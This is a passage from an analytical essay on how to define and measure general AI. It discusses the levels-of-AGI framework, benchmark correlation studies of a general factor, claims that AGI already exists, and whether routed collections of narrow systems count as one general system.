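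The agents also built on human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved fluid flows into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an external force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems with Alpöge, asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and said he got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

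Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, so the system's reliance on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is no reason to deny it credit. The help it had during the run matters more, because staff chose the problem and passed ideas around. To judge whether the model could do a mathematician's whole job, we would need to know how it would have done without them. The computing alone cost several million dollars, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine, so few people could repeat the experiment even if they had the model.

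### Separate scales for skill and breadth

*Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper that argues for defining AGI by potential rather than deployment, also separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a translation program with translators rather than with all adults. Their examples are from January 2024, before the first reasoning models, and are now out of date.

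| Level | Standard | Narrow examples, January 2024 | General examples, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
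| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system can reach a higher level on a few tasks than it does overall. Morris and colleagues thought the best chatbots of the time were already Competent at short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging overall. Someone who showed only those essays and programs could have made an Emerging system look Competent.

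The levels also explain some of the disagreement over whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI with the Emerging level, and OpenAI's Charter definition with Virtuoso, three levels higher. Two people using these different definitions could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Placing current models in the table would take a much wider range of tests than anyone has published. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index gives a rough indication for freelance projects. If the professionals in that test were typical, a system at their median would match or beat them about half the time, so Fable 5.2 was slightly below Competent on average. But it could have reached that average by doing some kinds of project very well and others very badly.

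The general column has only one degree of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees, above a zero for systems that can't do anything:

- **G.1:** one specific task, such as AlphaGo's playing of Go
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as the driving and navigation that Waymo's cars do
- **G.3:** several domains that need different mental abilities, such as language, logic and creative work
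- **G.4:** most domains of human mental work
- **G.5:** all human mental tasks in every domain

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both rated G.3, although Claude could use tools and handle more complicated goals. That makes sense because the scale measures breadth and has separate measures for such differences. But it doesn't set the score a system needs to count as operating "successfully" in a domain, and that choice can determine whether the system counts as general. With a pass mark of 15, all three systems in the invented table above pass every task and count as general, but with a pass mark of 40, all three count as narrow. Anyone who calls a system general should therefore say how well it has to do each task.

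### Do models' abilities rise together?

Psychologists think about generality differently. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

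The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because many benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out, and developers of later models stopped reporting old ones. Krakauer had enough data to compare eight benchmarks with one another. All 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly together and 0 means that they have no such relation. This result leaves out the newer benchmarks. In a separate comparison, scores on the coding test HumanEval and the harder knowledge test MMLU-Pro had a correlation of only 0.04.

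Krakauer then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. A large share for this first component means that one factor explains most of the differences. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*.

The share would be 25% for four unrelated tests and 92.5% for four tests that all had correlations of 0.9 with one another. In studies of people, it is usually 40–60%. The table shows Krakauer's results for four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

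| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019–February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023–March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April–September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% came as reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 arrived. Krakauer suggests that a second factor had appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a great deal, but says this can't be confirmed. Four models are far too few to establish it, and adding one more could change the result.

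A fall from 92% to 77% on a set of five benchmarks has better support, with seven models in each period. It happened between the second and third periods, before reasoning models could have had much effect. Krakauer attributes it to companies beginning to specialise, for example by training models further on code. Another possible cause is that average scores rose from 59% to 80% between those periods. Once most models are near the top of a test, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so correlations would fall even if the models were as broad as before.

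The correlations can also be inflated because later models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will look related if the sample covers several years. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting each benchmark's steady upward trend. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the share of variation explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%. Every correlation stayed positive, so models that are good at one of these tests do tend to be good at the others. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, covered 591 models and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation.

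Krakauer's evidence for specialisation underneath the general factor is weaker. With the first component removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

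Correlations between models' test scores don't measure how well any model performs. Three models that scored 10, 20 and 30 on every test would all be poor, yet the first component would explain all of the variation in their scores. It would explain a much smaller share for three excellent models that scored between 95 and 99 on every test in no particular order. So a fall in that share doesn't mean that models are becoming less general in the sense of passing fewer kinds of task.

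Krakauer's results show that language models are unlike the invented systems A, B and C, whose scores are negatively correlated for every pair of tasks. But the results cover only language models on written tests, so they can't justify adding AlphaFold's or Waymo's successes to those of language models.

### The case that general AI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig avoid the quantifier error because they argue that a single language model from 2023 was already general in five ways: it could discuss almost any topic, perform many tasks, work with images and other media as well as text, use dozens of languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

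Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base most of their argument on language models' ability to learn from the prompt. In their view, a narrow system does what its engineers trained it to do, and training it on many tasks still leaves it narrow, because the engineers had to think of every task beforehand. A language model can attempt a task that nobody foresaw, as long as someone can describe it. They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow, unreliable and hard to use.

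Morris and colleagues reply that breadth has to come with performance, so a model that can attempt any sum but often gets it wrong isn't general enough. This was a strong objection in 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes. It is weaker against a model that scores 97.6% on some of the hardest mathematics problems in any benchmark, though Astra's results on long office workflows show that it still applies.

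In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argue that it does. They think we should judge a model as we judge a person, by increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test. Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes a gold medal at an international olympiad, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues believe that leading language models have reached the expert tier, and that general intelligence doesn't require the superhuman one.

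A few failures are poor evidence that a model isn't general. When critics point to something a model can't do, as they often do, Chen and colleagues reply that no human masters everything either. A brilliant chemist may be unable to read music or drive a car, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. If "general" meant able to do every possible task, people would fail too, since we can't find our way by echoes as bats do.

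The reply also suggests that a fair comparison sets one AI system against one person, or all AI systems against all people. Comparing "AI" with a single person favors AI, because it sets the best of many systems against one individual. Comparing one model with the best human in every field is unfair to the model. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) avoids both mistakes by using one well-educated adult as the standard and dividing human intelligence into broad abilities that researchers can test separately.

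But the reply works only if a model's gaps are like a person's. The chemist could learn to drive in a few months, and her skill in chemistry is good evidence that she can also plan a journey or follow a recipe. A model's expert score is weaker evidence of ordinary competence, for the reason Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave about exams. Morris and colleagues also count learning new skills among the requirements for generality. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are some of the best evidence that a model can learn new skills quickly, although learning a game in one sitting is much easier than learning a profession.

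A system that reliably does a task has that capability, whatever happens inside it. Some critics object that engineers built language models to predict text, so we shouldn't interpret their answers as we would a person's. This objection matters little to a claim about capability, though it does matter to whether models think or understand as people do.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester also says that AGI is here, using a definition it had published 13 months earlier. That is better practice than choosing a definition after seeing the results. Forrester says that either Astra or Claude Fable meets the definition in "the right harness", so its claim is about individual systems and avoids the quantifier error. A reader can accept or reject the definition, and check whether either system meets it.

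### When a set of narrow systems counts as one

Suppose someone puts systems A, B and C behind a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to the most suitable system. The user sees one text box and gets a score of about 95 on every task. In the ordinary sense, she has a system that can do all three.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future in which many AI systems each do a limited job, such as translation or engineering design. He called this model "comprehensive AI services". Together, the systems could eventually cover any task people want done, because developing new services would itself be one of the services. Drexler thought people could get the benefits usually expected from AGI without needing a single agent with its own long-term goals to do everything.

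His model shows that "AI can do every task" could one day be true, and enormously important, even if no single AI model does every task. The earlier objection was to treating a loose collection as one system when nobody had combined its parts. A collection with a router seems to count as one general system if it meets a few conditions.

In a test of general ability, no person should choose the system for each task. If an expert picks system A for contracts and system B for X-rays, part of the ability is the expert's. If a router makes the choice instead, the router and the systems behind it should stay the same throughout the test, by Harding and Sharadin's rule of thumb.

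**The parts can work together.** Many jobs mix skills, and mistakes add up. Treat the scores in the table as chances of success, and suppose a job has ten steps that succeed or fail independently. With a perfect router, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole job about 60% of the time. If the router picks the wrong system one time in ten, the chance of success falls to about 88% per step and about 28% for the whole job. A demonstration that uses separate tasks wouldn't show this.

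**The system can cope with new tasks.** A router can't help with a request that none of its systems can handle. Drexler proposes building a new service in such cases, so the time and money this costs are part of the test. If a team of engineers needs six months to build the service, the collection is only as general as its current services. If the collection can build the service itself in an hour, it is general in much the same way as a person who learns quickly.

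A collection whose parts belong to several companies is one system only for someone who can use all of them. Inside OpenAI, the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof and the one that checked it were parts of a single project, but people outside the company had only Astra.

Some commercial products already use routers. When ChatGPT switched to GPT-5 in 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer, and Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Both designs are sensible and neither makes the product less general, but a product's score may differ from that of one of its models, so anyone making a claim should specify whether it is about the product or a model.

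### Judging a general model by a restricted version

People also make the opposite mistake when they test a model with some of its abilities switched off and conclude that it is narrow. Many of the benchmarks in Krakauer's study, for example, measure what a model can do without tools, though recent models normally work with search engines and programs that run code. Krakauer compares this to testing a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down.

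Safeguards and harnesses can have the same effect. For example, classifiers kept Claude Fable 5 from making any progress in Anthropic's hacking tests. Someone who asks a free chatbot to add up a column of figures and gets a wrong answer learns something about that product, but very little about what the company's best model can do with a calculator.

IEEE Spectrum notes that test-takers can seem unintelligent because the procedure is unfamiliar or they have trouble perceiving the material. A model that receives a chart as a garbled string of characters may fail a question it could answer from the picture. The tester can check for this by asking the question again in a different format.

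A claim about what users of a restricted version can do should be tested on that version. But if a sceptic says that no general model exists, a fair test uses the least restricted version of one model, with the same tools and settings for every task.
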